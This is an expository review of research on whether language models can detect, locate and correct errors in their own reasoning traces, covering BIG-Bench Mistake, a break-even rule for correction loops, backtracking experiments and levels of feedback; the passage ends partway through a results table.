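# Finding errors versus fixing them in language model reasoning

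## Detecting, locating and repairing an error: terms, measures and early work

A large language model produces text piece by piece, and each new piece depends on the text before it. On problems that take several steps, such as a long sum or a logic puzzle, models tend to do better when they write out the steps before answering. These written steps are called a reasoning trace. Some of the steps are wrong, and a wrong step tends to lead to further errors because the model continues from it.

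The obvious way to correct a model's errors is to ask it to check its own work, which researchers call self-correction. Through most of 2023 they disagreed about whether this helped. Some of the disagreement arose because the term covers noticing an error, locating it and fixing it. Late that year, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, tested finding and fixing separately on a dataset they named BIG-Bench Mistake. Models were poor at locating the first wrong step, but often reached the right answer when told where it was.

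### One wrong step

Take a small problem. A shopper buys 4 pens at 3 dollars each and 6 notebooks at 5 dollars each, and pays with a 50-dollar note. How much change is due? Suppose a model writes:

1. The pens cost 4 × 3 = 12 dollars.
2. The notebooks cost 6 × 5 = 35 dollars.
3. Together they cost 12 + 35 = 47 dollars.
4. The change is 50 − 47 = 3 dollars.

Six fives make 30, so the bill comes to 42 dollars and the change to 8.

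Error detection means judging that a trace or its answer is wrong, without saying where the error is. Error localization means identifying the faulty step, here step 2, or reporting that the trace has no fault. Error correction means producing the correct value, here 8, by editing the trace or regenerating part of it.

It is easy to detect, locate or repair an error without doing all three. A shopkeeper who redoes the sum and gets 8 can tell that 3 is wrong without reading the trace. A model that starts over may reach 8 without noticing the error. A checker can correctly identify step 2 as the mistake and then rewrite it as 6 × 5 = 36, which is also wrong.

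A faulty trace can still end in a right answer. If the model had also made a mistake in step 3 and added 12 and 35 to get 42, the two errors would have cancelled and it would have reached the correct answer, 8. Researchers testing detection therefore have to specify whether they mean errors in the answer or in the steps.

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, tested the three abilities as separate tasks, running three older chat models on 500 of the harder problems from GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems. GPT-3.5 recognised 137 of its 168 wrong solutions as wrong, but fixed only 45 of them when the prompt asked it to verify and correct its work. Claude 3 Haiku recognised 15 of its 148 wrong solutions and fixed 43, so at least 28 of its repairs were to solutions that it had judged correct when asked about them separately. Li interprets this as a sign that some models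 correct errors by accident, by solving the problem again. Li tested detection only on wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100%, and part of GPT-3.5's high rate may simply reflect a tendency to say "incorrect".

### Why annotators stop at the first error

To test localization, someone has to mark where the errors are. Step 2 of the shopping trace is easy to label, but step 3 is ambiguous. Its arithmetic is correct, since 12 and 35 make 47, but it is false as a statement about the bill, so two careful annotators could reasonably give it opposite labels. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give this ambiguity as their reason for marking only the earliest error in *ProcessBench*, a larger collection of located errors. Tyen and colleagues had their annotators skip the rest of a trace after the first wrong step for the same reason.

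The convention goes back at least to 2022, when Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to find the first step where the reasoning is incorrect, or after which nobody can reach the correct solution without revising that step. *AutoPRM* (2024) repeats this definition and counts every later step as incorrect by default. Other datasets leave the later steps unlabelled, which seems better because a later step, such as 12 + 35 = 47, can still be correct in itself.

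Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) point out in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that when annotators cannot look up the final answer, deciding whether a solution is correct amounts to looking for its first mistake. Annotators read until they find a mistake or reach the end, so recording a mistake's location adds almost no work.

A system can also use the label to backtrack, by cutting the trace just before the first error and generating the rest again. The steps it keeps are all sound and are called the clean prefix. In the shopping example, the clean prefix is step 1. If the system cut one step too early, the model would only have to price the pens again, but if it cut one step too late, it would keep the 35 and everything that follows from it.

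Labeling a trace only by its first mistake loses information. If step 4 had read 50 − 47 = 13, the trace would contain a second, independent mistake but would still be labeled "step 2". The label also depends on where the line breaks fall. If the first two steps were merged, the label would change to "step 1", although the reasoning would be the same word for word.

### Scoring a checker

The usual score for localization is exact-match accuracy. The checker returns a step number or reports no error, and it gets credit only when its answer matches the annotators' label. For the shopping trace, "step 3" and "no error" both get no credit. The score therefore ignores how close a wrong answer was. It also treats answers that are too early the same as answers that are too late, although the two affect backtracking differently.

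One accuracy figure for a whole dataset can mislead, because it depends on how many of the traces are faulty. Imagine a checker that is right on 80% of fault-free traces and on 40% of faulty ones. If half the traces are faulty, it scores 60% overall. If 85% of them are, it scores 46%, and nothing about the checker has changed. Zheng and colleagues get around this by computing the two accuracies separately and taking their harmonic mean, which they call F1:

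F1 = 2 × (accuracy on faulty traces) × (accuracy on fault-free traces) ÷ (sum of the two accuracies)

For 80% and 40% this is 0.64 ÷ 1.2, or 53%, whereas the ordinary average would be 60%. The harmonic mean leans towards the lower figure, and it is hard on one-sided checkers. A checker that passes every trace gets everything right on the fault-free ones and nothing right on the faulty ones. Its ordinary average is a respectable-looking 50%. Its F1 is zero. (Elsewhere in machine learning F1 usually means the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so two papers may report an "F1" and mean different things.)

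F1 does not distinguish a lenient checker from a harsh one. Swapping the 80% and the 40% still gives an F1 of 53%, even though one checker misses more errors and the other flags more correct work. For detection, researchers often measure the two separately, as recall, the share of wrong answers that a check flags, and specificity, the share of right answers that it leaves alone. Which kind of mistake does more harm depends on how many answers were right to begin with.

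### The break-even rule

Let *a* be the share of answers that are right at the start. A correction loop then goes over all of them. It fixes a share *f* of the wrong answers and breaks a share *b* of the right ones. Afterwards the accuracy is

*a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*f*

where the first term counts the right answers that survived and the second counts the wrong ones that the loop repaired. Subtract the starting accuracy *a* and the change is (1 − *a*)*f* − *ab*. The loop helps when this is positive, which means *f* > *a*(*f* + *b*), or

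*a* < *f* / (*f* + *b*)

If a loop fixes 30% of wrong answers and breaks 5% of right ones, its break-even point is a starting accuracy of 0.30 ÷ 0.35, or about 86%. A model that starts at 70% gains 5.5 points, but one that starts at 95% loses 3.25 points because it has so few wrong answers to fix and so many right ones to break.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, derived the accuracy equation in slightly different notation, and Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, worked out the boundary between gain and loss. In his form of the rule, accuracy rises only if *f* exceeds *b* multiplied by *a*/(1 − *a*). That multiplier is 3 for a model that starts at 75% and 19 for one that starts at 95%. At 95%, a loop that breaks more than one right answer in 19 lowers accuracy even if it repairs every error. These results are arithmetic rather than a theory about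 language models, and they hold for any before-and-after count on the same problems.

The table applies it to measured cases. The rates for Llama 3 8B and GPT-4 Turbo come from Yang and colleagues. The counts behind the other rows come from Zhang's *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026), which tracked which answers changed across 29 models. BoolQ is a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages.

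| Model and task | Right at start | Wrong answers fixed (*f*) | Right answers broken (*b*) | Break-even point | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 65% | +25.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 71.0% | 44.9% | 8.3% | 84% | +7.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 92% | +6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 87% | −1.1 |
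| GPT-4 Turbo, GSM8K | 93.6% | 23.9% | 3.2% | 88% | −1.5 |

GPT-4 Turbo changed a smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones than any other model here, but its accuracy still fell. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose 25 points even though it changed nearly a fifth of its right answers to wrong ones.

That last gain looks a little too good, though. The starting accuracy of 17.4% is very low for this model, since its predecessor scored 71% on the same benchmark in the other experiment. One possible explanation is that the scoring program failed to find the answer in some of the model's first outputs but found it in the second. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) warns that such cases are recorded as repairs even though the reasoning hasn't changed. In its measurements of small and mid-sized models, formatting differences of this kind accounted for almost all of the change in accuracy. Anyone who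 reports *f* and *b* should check how many of the first answers marked wrong were only unreadable to the scoring program.

For a given model, *f* and *b* also vary with the prompt. Yang and colleagues normally asked for a revision by repeating the question, which gave the Llama 3 8B figures in the table. When they used a prompt that pushed the model to find errors, it fixed slightly more of its wrong answers on GSM8K (47.9%) but made 22.3% of its right ones wrong. This lowers the break-even point to 68%, below the model's starting accuracy of 71%. By the equation above, changing only the prompt turns a gain of seven points into a loss of about two.

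For a loop that revises only what a checker has flagged, *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) splits each of the two rates into a product. The fix rate *f* is the checker's recall times the chance that a flagged error gets repaired. The break rate *b* is the share of right answers that are falsely flagged times the chance that revising one makes it wrong. For example, a recall of 40% and a repair rate of 75% give *f* = 30%. If 10% of right answers are falsely flagged and half of those go wrong when revised, *b* = 5%. These are the rates of the earlier loop with a break-even point of 86%. When detection is this weak, better repair helps little. Even perfect repairs would raise the break-even point only to 89%, whereas either doubling the recall or halving the false alarms would raise it to 92% with the repair rate still at 75%.

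### What researchers had found by late 2023

Early results on self-critique were encouraging, but they came mostly from tasks other than reasoning. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models at OpenAI to summarise some aspect of a text, judge whether a summary had flaws, describe a flaw, and write a better summary in response. When a writer had planted a flaw in a summary, human readers found it 45% of the time with the model's critiques and 27% of the time without. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to fault, and unlike small models, they could use the critiques to improve their summaries.

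In a measurement relevant to the later debate, they compared how well a model could tell a good answer from a poor one with how well it could describe the flaw in words. They found no clear sign that the second ability was catching up with the first as models grew. They concluded that models may have relevant knowledge about a flaw that they don't express in their critiques. This is close to a gap between detection and localization, though it was measured on summaries, where a flaw is often an omission and so has no location.

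*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, March 2023) dropped the special training. One model writes an answer, gives feedback on it and revises it using that feedback, with a separate prompt for each step. The cycle repeats up to four times. The average gain across seven tasks was around 20 points, and GPT-4's score on one of them, writing dialogue responses, rose from 25.4 to 74.6.

Mathematics was the exception. GPT-3.5 stayed at 64.1%, ChatGPT went from 74.8% to 75.0%, and GPT-4 from 92.9% to 93.1%. Madaan and colleagues traced this to the feedback step, where ChatGPT responded to 94% of the problems by saying that everything looked good. In terms of the break-even rule, the model flagged so few answers that the loop could neither fix nor break many. When an outside source told the model whether its current answer was wrong, the gain on mathematics rose to 5 points or more, so the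 model could evidently repair some errors that it didn't notice on its own.

Other work from the same months relied on such an outside source, though readers could easily miss it. Reflexion, a method by Shinn and colleagues, has a model write a short reflection on a failed attempt and then try again with the reflection in view. The reported gains were large. But Tyen and colleagues note that Reflexion used the true answer to decide when to stop, as did RCI, another method of the time. A loop that stops as soon as an answer is right never changes a right answer to a wrong one. Its *b* is zero and its break-even point is 100%, so it cannot lower accuracy, however weak the model's own judgement is.

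Lightman and colleagues, also at OpenAI, focused instead on individual steps. They paid people to read model-written solutions to competition mathematics problems and mark each step as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first negative step. The annotators could see the correct final answer but no worked solution, so that they would not be tied to one method. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. Most of these solutions were wrong because the team selected ones with wrong answers that its current scoring model rated highly, as these were the most useful for training that model.

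They used the labels to train a process reward model, which scores every step of a trace. When the model chose the best of many attempts at each problem, its choice was correct on 78.2% of a held-out set, clearly better than both a majority vote among the attempts and a model trained only on whether final answers were right. So a model could learn to judge individual steps, at least from a great deal of human labelling. However, the test measured whether the model could pick a good solution, which it can do without being able to identify the bad step in a poor one.

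The paper that changed the mood came in October 2023. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, took the published prompts and ran them twice, once with the true answer deciding when to stop and once without it. With it, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K, and from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. (On a multiple-choice question every "wrong, try again" also rules out an option, so even blind guessing would gain something.) Without it, the gains disappeared:

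| Model and task | First answer | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| Llama 2 70B, GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

They tried other wordings of the feedback prompt on GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2. Some did less damage, and none produced a gain.

Huang and colleagues also found simpler explanations for two more reported successes. In one Self-Refine task, the model had to write text using every word in a long list, but the first prompt had not clearly asked for all of them. When the prompt did, the first attempt included 81.8% of the words, and a round of self-correction lowered that to 75.1%. Debate between several copies of a model did improve on a single answer, but with nine responses it scored 83.0% on GSM8K, while a majority vote over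 nine independent answers scored 88.2%.

GPT-4 was tested on only 200 GSM8K problems, and its correct answers fell from 191 to 183 after the first round of self-correction. Because only nine answers were wrong at the start, Reitich has since worked out that this round must have broken between 8 and 17 right answers and fixed between none and nine wrong ones. With the true answer as a guide, the loop fixed exactly four wrong answers. The sample is small, but the direction of the change fits the break-even rule, under which a model that starts above 95% accuracy has almost nothing to gain.

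Self-correction does not always lower accuracy. In a study a year later, Yang and colleagues asked each model the same question again, and 7 of the 11 models improved on GSM8K, most of them slightly. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) found no earlier work that showed success on general tasks with feedback from a prompted model alone. It did find good results where reliable feedback came from outside the model.

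Huang and colleagues explained their results by saying that models "cannot properly judge the correctness of their reasoning". This fits what ChatGPT did in the Self-Refine experiments, and it may well be right. But they had the model review its answer and then rewrite it, and they scored only the final answer, so a model that missed the error would get the same score as one that found it but failed to fix it. Separating these two failures required telling a model where its mistake was and testing whether it could fix it.

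## The 2023 experiment that separated finding mistakes from correcting them

In the autumn of 2023, Tyen and colleagues at Google tested their suspicion that the models in Huang and colleagues' experiments had failed because they could not find their own mistakes. They needed reasoning traces whose errors had known locations. The only public collection they knew of, PRM800K, covered only mathematics, and its solutions came from a model with extra mathematical training, so they built their own collection.

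### Building BIG-Bench Mistake

The experiment used five tasks from BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests for language models. In word sorting, the model puts a list of words into alphabetical order. In tracking shuffled objects, people swap items several times and the model works out who ends up with what. In logical deduction, it uses clues to work out the order of a few objects. In multistep arithmetic, it calculates a long sum with brackets, and in Dyck languages, it supplies the missing closing brackets of a sequence. Google's PaLM 2 did badly on all five tasks, so it would produce plenty of mistakes, and people can check each step without special knowledge.

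Unicorn, the large version of PaLM 2, wrote the traces one step at a time. A program inserted "Thought 1:", let the model write to the end of the line, inserted "Thought 2:", and so on, which fixed the boundaries between steps. The temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, was zero, so the model always wrote its most likely continuation.

For four of the tasks, the team kept 300 traces each, 255 with a wrong answer and 45 with a right one. Annotators' time was expensive, so the team wanted as many mistakes as possible, but it included some sound traces so that annotators would not feel obliged to find a fault in every one. At least three people read each trace, and the majority decided the label. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was between 0.979 and 0.998. The 986 Dyck traces follow such a rigid pattern that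 a program did most of the labelling by comparing each step with a standard one. The dataset has 2,186 traces in all.

The paper's example comes from word sorting. The model had to sort *hypochlorite*, *ponderosa*, *phone* and *credulity*, and its reasoning went roughly like this:

1. The first letters are h, p, p and c.
2. So *credulity* comes first and *hypochlorite* second, which leaves *ponderosa* and *phone*.
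3. The second letters of those two are o and h.
4. So *phone* comes before *ponderosa*, and the order is *credulity*, *phone*, *ponderosa*.
5. The answer is *credulity*, *hypochlorite*, *phone*, *ponderosa*.

The first error is in step 4, which drops *hypochlorite*. Step 5 quietly puts the word back, and the answer is right.

Such traces are common in the dataset. In logical deduction, annotators found a mistake in 294 of the 300 traces although 45 of the answers were right, so at least 39 right answers came from faulty reasoning. The reverse happened in multistep arithmetic, where 255 answers were wrong but only 238 traces contained a mistake, so at least 17 wrong answers came from traces without one. Tyen and colleagues suggest that such cases can arise when the scoring program fails to recognise a right answer or when the question is faulty.

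### Three ways of asking for the location

They gave the traces to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, always with three worked examples in the prompt, and asked for the first error in three ways. The cheapest was to show the whole trace and ask for a step number, or "No" if there was no mistake. The second was to show the trace up to a given step, ask whether that step was right, and repeat for every step, taking the first rejected step as the location. The third also went step by step, but had the model reason in writing about each step before judging it. (They did not run GPT-4 Turbo this third way because of the cost.)

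GPT-4 did best overall, with 52.87% exact matches when it gave a plain yes or no on each step. With the same prompt, GPT-4 Turbo reached 48.33% and GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 14.78%. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports that reasoning models have since done far better than these 2023 models on the same dataset.

Even in 2023, the average covered a wide range of results. GPT-4 could find mistakes in tracking shuffled objects, where it located 90.67% correctly when it reasoned about each step. On Dyck languages, when given the whole trace, it located 17.06% correctly.

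The prompts rank differently when GPT-4's results are split by whether the trace had a mistake. The percentages below are averages across the five tasks, weighted equally, and the last column is the harmonic mean of the two before it.

| Prompt given to GPT-4 | All traces | Faulty traces | Fault-free traces | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trace | 39.8% | 35% | 84% | 50% |
| Each step, yes or no | 52.9% | 50% | 78% | 61% |
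| Each step, with written reasoning | 43.4% | 44% | 36% | 40% |

Reasoning about each step has higher overall accuracy than looking at the whole trace, but it has the lowest harmonic mean of the three methods because it flags an error in nearly two out of three traces that have none. These false alarms barely lower overall accuracy because so few of the traces are error-free.

Tyen and colleagues think the false alarms come from the number of judgements, since each check adds another chance of a false alarm. Suppose a model wrongly rejects 5% of sound steps, independently of one another. It would then pass 77% of sound traces with five steps, but only 28% of those with 25. Dyck traces average 24.5 steps, and GPT-4 with written reasoning passed about 14% of the sound ones. This is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation, because written reasoning also produced more false alarms than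 plain yes-or-no answers, which involve just as many checks. GPT-4's score on fault-free logical deduction traces fell from 100% to 0% when it reasoned about each step, but there were only six such traces, so this drop is weak evidence.

The final version of the paper also tests PaLM 2 Unicorn, the model that had written the traces. When shown whole traces, it almost always answered "no mistake". It passed every error-free trace in four of the tasks, but it located no more than 6% of the errors in any task. With written reasoning on each step, it found 57% of the errors in tracking objects and between 11% and 22% in the other tasks. Because PaLM 2 also did the correcting, the correction results should be compared with these scores rather than GPT-4's.

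Tyen and colleagues then tried judging answers by searching for mistakes. If the model found a mistake, the answer was classified as wrong, and otherwise as right. They scored these classifications with a weighted average of F1 scores. Because 85% of the answers were wrong, a checker that called every answer wrong would score 78. GPT-4, judging each step with a yes or no, scored between 76 and 86 depending on the task. The researchers concluded that looking for mistakes is a poor way to tell whether an answer is right.

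The conclusion may underrate the models, because the dataset limits how high any model could score. In logical deduction, a model that located mistakes perfectly would flag 294 traces, including at least 39 with right answers, and would score about 82 at most. GPT-4 Turbo scored 86 there with the whole-trace prompt. It could exceed the score for perfect localization only because a trace can contain flawed reasoning and still reach the right answer.

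### Backtracking from a known error

For the second half of the experiment the team used a procedure that it named backtracking. Tyen (2024), in *Can large language models identify and correct their mistakes?*, a blog post on the work, sets it out in five steps:

1. The model writes a trace at temperature zero.
2. Something outside the model supplies the location of the first mistake. In the main experiment this was the annotators' label.
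3. The program cuts the trace just before that step and has the model write the step again eight times, now at temperature 1, so that the versions differ.
4. The program throws out any version identical to the original mistake. From the rest it keeps the one to which the model gives the highest probability.
5. The model continues from the new step to the end, again at temperature zero.

In the word-sorting example, the model would keep steps 1 to 3 and write eight new versions of step 4. The program would discard exact copies of the original step and choose the most probable remaining version, which with luck would include *hypochlorite*. A version that left out the same word but was phrased differently would pass the filter. If the trace is labeled as having no mistake, the program leaves it unchanged.

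Tyen stresses that knowing where a mistake is differs from knowing the right answer. The procedure doesn't use the right answer, so it can turn a right answer into a wrong one, unlike the loops that stopped as soon as an answer was right. The team therefore counted gains among traces that started with a wrong answer and losses among those that started with a right one. As a baseline, it ran the same procedure from a random location. The break-even points in the table follow from these rates by the rule in the previous section.

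| Task | Average steps | True location: gain / loss in points | Random location: gain / loss in points | Break-even point, true / random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 11.7 | +23.53 / −11.11 | +11.76 / −15.56 | 68% / 43% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 5.4 | +43.92 / −6.67 | +20.39 / −6.67 | 87% / 75% |
| Logical deduction | 8.3 | +36.86 / −11.43 | +21.57 / −13.33 | 76% / 62% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 5.0 | +18.04 / 0 | +10.59 / −8.89 | 100% / 54% |
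| Dyck languages | 24.5 | +18.06 / −6.82 | +5.16 / −15.91 | 73% / 24% |

In the tracking objects task, backtracking from the true location of the mistake fixed 43.92% of the wrong answers and broke 6.67% of the right ones. At those rates, even with every mistake correctly located, backtracking would lower the accuracy of a model that already gets more than about 87% of answers right (0.4392 ÷ (0.4392 + 0.0667)). Tyen and colleagues give two examples for this task: a model that started at 50% accuracy would rise to 68.6%, and one that started at 99% would fall to 92.8%.

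Correct labels can turn a right answer into a wrong one, but only if the trace contains a mistake, as in the word-sorting example. Cutting that trace at step 4 replaces a mistake the model later recovered from with a new step that may lead to a wrong answer. How often this happens depends on how often the model reaches right answers through faulty steps, which will differ between models.

The losses are also estimated from very few traces. The 6.67% loss in tracking objects is 3 answers out of 45. A standard 95% interval for that rate runs from about 2% to 18%, which would put the break-even point anywhere between 71% and 95%. Multistep arithmetic had no losses among 45 traces, but the same kind of interval reaches about 8%, where the break-even point would be near 70%. The estimate for Dyck languages is a little more certain because it had 88 traces with right answers. The gains are firmer,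 since they come from 504 wrong answers for Dyck languages and 255 for each of the other tasks. Tyen and colleagues point out the small number of right-answer traces and leave a fuller test to later work.

The random baseline did surprisingly well, achieving between 46% and 59% of the gain from the true location in four of the five tasks. Some of this is luck, because a random choice often hits the right step in a trace of five. Cutting too early also removes the mistake. Dyck traces are long, so a random cut usually misses, and there the baseline got less than a third of the gain. Compared with the random baseline, knowing the location added 24 points in tracking objects, 15 in logical deduction, 13 in Dyck languages, 12 in word sorting and 7 in arithmetic, which is a good deal less than the full gains.

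### How accurate the location has to be

Nobody has the annotators' labels outside an experiment, so the team simulated classifiers of varying accuracy to see how good a substitute would need to be. A classifier with 70% accuracy, for example, returned the true location 70% of the time and otherwise a wrong one, chosen so that the overall distribution of locations matched the dataset's. For most tasks, the gains exceeded the losses once accuracy reached about 60 to 70%. GPT-4's best overall score, 52.87%, is below that range.

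The range Tyen and colleagues report shows when backtracking starts to help a model that gets half its answers right. They compared the percentage of wrong answers fixed with the percentage of right answers broken, and equal percentages cancel out only when the model starts at 50% accuracy. A model that starts at 80% needs a fix rate four times its break rate to break even. According to the table, backtracking reaches that ratio only in tracking objects and arithmetic, even when given the true mistake locations.

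The random baseline also seems inconsistent with the simulation. In three of the five tasks, picking a location at random produced a larger gain than loss, although such a location is right far less than 60% of the time. This may be partly because the simulated classifier makes different errors, with its wrong locations drawn from the dataset's own distribution. A real classifier would make different errors again, perhaps missing subtle mistakes or often choosing a location one step away from the right one. A locator's usefulness depends on more than its exact-match accuracy, so the 60 to 70% figure is only a rough guide for tasks of this kind.

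To test whether a small model could supply the error locations, the team trained PaLM 2 Otter, a much smaller relative of Unicorn, to judge single steps as right or wrong. They trained it on four of the tasks and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each task in turn. Because data was scarce, they labeled every step after the first mistake as wrong, though no annotator had looked at those steps. The small classifier scored higher than prompted Unicorn by 22.59 points on Dyck languages, 19.67 on tracking objects, 11.66 on word sorting and 4.00 on arithmetic, but 0.67 points lower on logical deduction.

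So some skill at finding mistakes carries over to tasks that a classifier has never seen, which is encouraging. But prompted Unicorn was a low bar, because it rarely reported a mistake. Adding the differences to Unicorn's scores on whole traces puts the classifier at about 38% on tracking objects, its best task, and at 6% on logical deduction. Both are far below the estimated 60% needed to replace the annotators. Unicorn did better on those two tasks when prompted one step at a time, reaching 38% on logical deduction with a plain yes or no and 56% on tracking objects with written reasoning.

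### Regenerating a step is not the same as repairing it

The first version of the paper, from November 2023, was titled *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them!* For publication in August 2024, the team added a condition to the title, making it *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them given the error location*. The new abstract makes stronger claims than the title, attributing poor self-correction to the models' inability to find mistakes and calling their ability to correct them robust.

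"Robust" overstates these results. When given the true location of the mistake, PaLM 2 fixed between 18% and 44% of its wrong answers, so more than half stayed wrong in every task. GPT-4, which was described as unable to find mistakes, located between 39% and 67% of them with its best prompt. These percentages measure different things and come from different models, so they don't show which ability is stronger. PaLM 2 also had only one round of backtracking, and a second might have caught mistakes it made after the first, but the results don't show that a model reliably fixes errors when given their location.

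During backtracking, the model's input includes neither its mistake nor any sign that one occurred. The model receives the problem and some sound opening steps, then writes the next step as before. A program deletes the bad step and blocks an exact repeat, so the model needs only a reasonable chance of writing a good one. This counts as error correction in the sense that a right answer replaces a wrong one, but it provides little evidence of whether the model can examine a faulty step, identify what is wrong with it and fix it.

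The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* makes the same distinction. It groups Tyen and colleagues' method with those that generate several candidates and select one, and it separates these methods from self-correction because they assume that the model will produce a right answer reasonably often anyway. It also criticizes experiments that rely on information unavailable in practice. Yet, much like Tyen and colleagues, it identifies the bottleneck as producing feedback rather than using it.

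In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) compare regeneration with a model that has learned to correct. They trained small models from scratch on artificial school problems, in which a typical mistake is to start computing a quantity before the values it depends on are known. A detector that read the model's internal state checked each sentence. When it flagged one, a program went back to the end of the previous sentence and let the model try again, up to ten times per solution. This raised accuracy from 78% to 80% on one set of hard problems. Another model, trained from the start on solutions that contained mistakes immediately followed by corrections, reached 95%.

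Ye and colleagues conclude that correcting an error is a different skill from trying again at random. They suspect that after a mistake the model has to change its internal computation to find another way forward, which sampling again does not make it do.

The two-point gain alone is weak evidence for this, though. The detector recognised only about 60% of the model's actual mistakes, and a perfect detector raised accuracy considerably further, so part of the shortfall came from missed errors. They also describe a case that bears directly on the 2023 title, in which GPT-4o made a mistake in the first line of a solution and could still claim the solution was right even when the prompt named that line. Backtracking would have deleted the line, so the model could not have gone on defending it.

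Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, start from the modest reading, treating correction as steering a model towards a solution it can already reach. They cut failed traces by a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, at ten evenly spaced points and generated 16 continuations from each. In the traces they show, the model often recovered after early cuts, but beyond a certain point its success rate dropped sharply and stayed low. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) gives a similar example from a competition problem. After a cut three quarters of the way through a flawed solution, the model continued along similar lines to another wrong answer.

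These results explain why the error's location helped PaLM 2 even though the model never saw its mistake. The program used the label to determine how much of the trace it could safely keep. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) still uses the error's location this way, cutting the trace there and resampling from the steps before it.

Recovery looks much less dependable when the wrong answer stays in view. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) told models that their answer to a four-option mathematics question was incorrect and asked them to reconsider. Ruling out the first answer and guessing among the other three would succeed a third of the time. Llama 3.1 405B corrected 16.8% of its wrong answers and Mistral Large 17.1%, both well below that rate. GPT-4o matched it at 33.4%, and only Claude 3.5 Sonnet (37.2%) and DeepSeek-R1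 (41.3%) did better. Tao and colleagues argue that if models failed only at detecting errors, every model should at least match the guessing rate.

That is a fair challenge to the claim that models' ability to correct mistakes is intact, but it doesn't overturn the 2023 result. The models learned only that the answer was wrong, not where the reasoning failed, and they had presumably missed the questions they found hardest. A model can also recognise an error without fixing it. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) includes examples of a model trained on multiplication that marks a step as wrong and then makes the same mistake again.

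The 2023 experiment has two further limits. Only PaLM 2 attempted corrections, so the GPT models have scores for finding mistakes but not for fixing them. Tyen and colleagues also describe their tasks as artificial, chosen so that nobody could dispute where a mistake was. Research on repairing real software offers a loose comparison, since the bugs are in someone else's program rather than a model's own reasoning, and the repair systems write patches instead of resuming a trace. *Beyond Localization* (2026) gave three automatic repair systems the true location of the fault in 300 bugs from real projects. All three improved, but they fixed only 40.3%, 43.0% and 39.0% of the bugs. This suggests that on harder material, much of the difficulty remains after the fault has been found.

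## How much a verdict, an error location or an explanation helps, 2024 to 2026

Backtracking uses an error's location to delete the faulty step, so the model tries again without the mistake in its input. The more common approach is to tell the model about the mistake and let it try again. The message can be anything from "wrong" to a full explanation, and more detailed messages usually take more work to produce. A program can often check a final answer at once, while finding the first faulty step usually requires someone to read the trace. Between 2024 and 2026, several groups measured how much the extra detail helps.

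### Levels of feedback

In step 2 of the shopping problem, the model priced six notebooks at 35 dollars instead of 30. Feedback on that trace could come at any of these levels:

| Level | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| No information | The question again, without the failed attempt |
| Verdict | "Your answer is wrong." |
| First error | "Your first mistake is in step 2." |
| All errors | A list of every faulty step |
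| Explanation | "Six notebooks at 5 dollars each do not cost 35. Work out that product again and redo the total." (The writer knows that the answer is 8.) |

Experiments rarely keep these levels fully separate. A message that locates the first error usually also describes it ("6 × 5 is not 35"), so it is partly an explanation.

The result also depends on whether the model sees its failed attempt when it tries again, and on what ends the loop. In most of the experiments below, the loop ends when an attempt matches a known answer or passes a sound verifier. A sound verifier is a checker, usually a program, that never accepts a wrong solution or rejects a right one. As with Reflexion, accuracy cannot fall in such a loop, and it usually rises even if the feedback is useless, because every round is another chance to succeed. A fair test therefore compares any kind of feedback with the same number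 of fresh attempts, checked the same way.

### A sound verifier on four puzzles

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) made that comparison with GPT-4 on 100 instances each of four puzzles. In Game of 24, the model combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, it colours the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour. In Blocksworld, it writes a sequence of moves that turns one arrangement of stacked blocks into another. Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with its vocabulary disguised.

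A program checked each answer. If the answer was wrong, GPT-4 received the puzzle again with all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them, for up to 15 rounds. The first-error message identified, for example, two connected points of the same colour, or the first impossible move in a plan and the condition it violated. In Game of 24, it gave the value of the proposed expression. For plain sampling, GPT-4 received only the original puzzle each time, until the program accepted an answer or the attempts ran out.

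| Percentage solved | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
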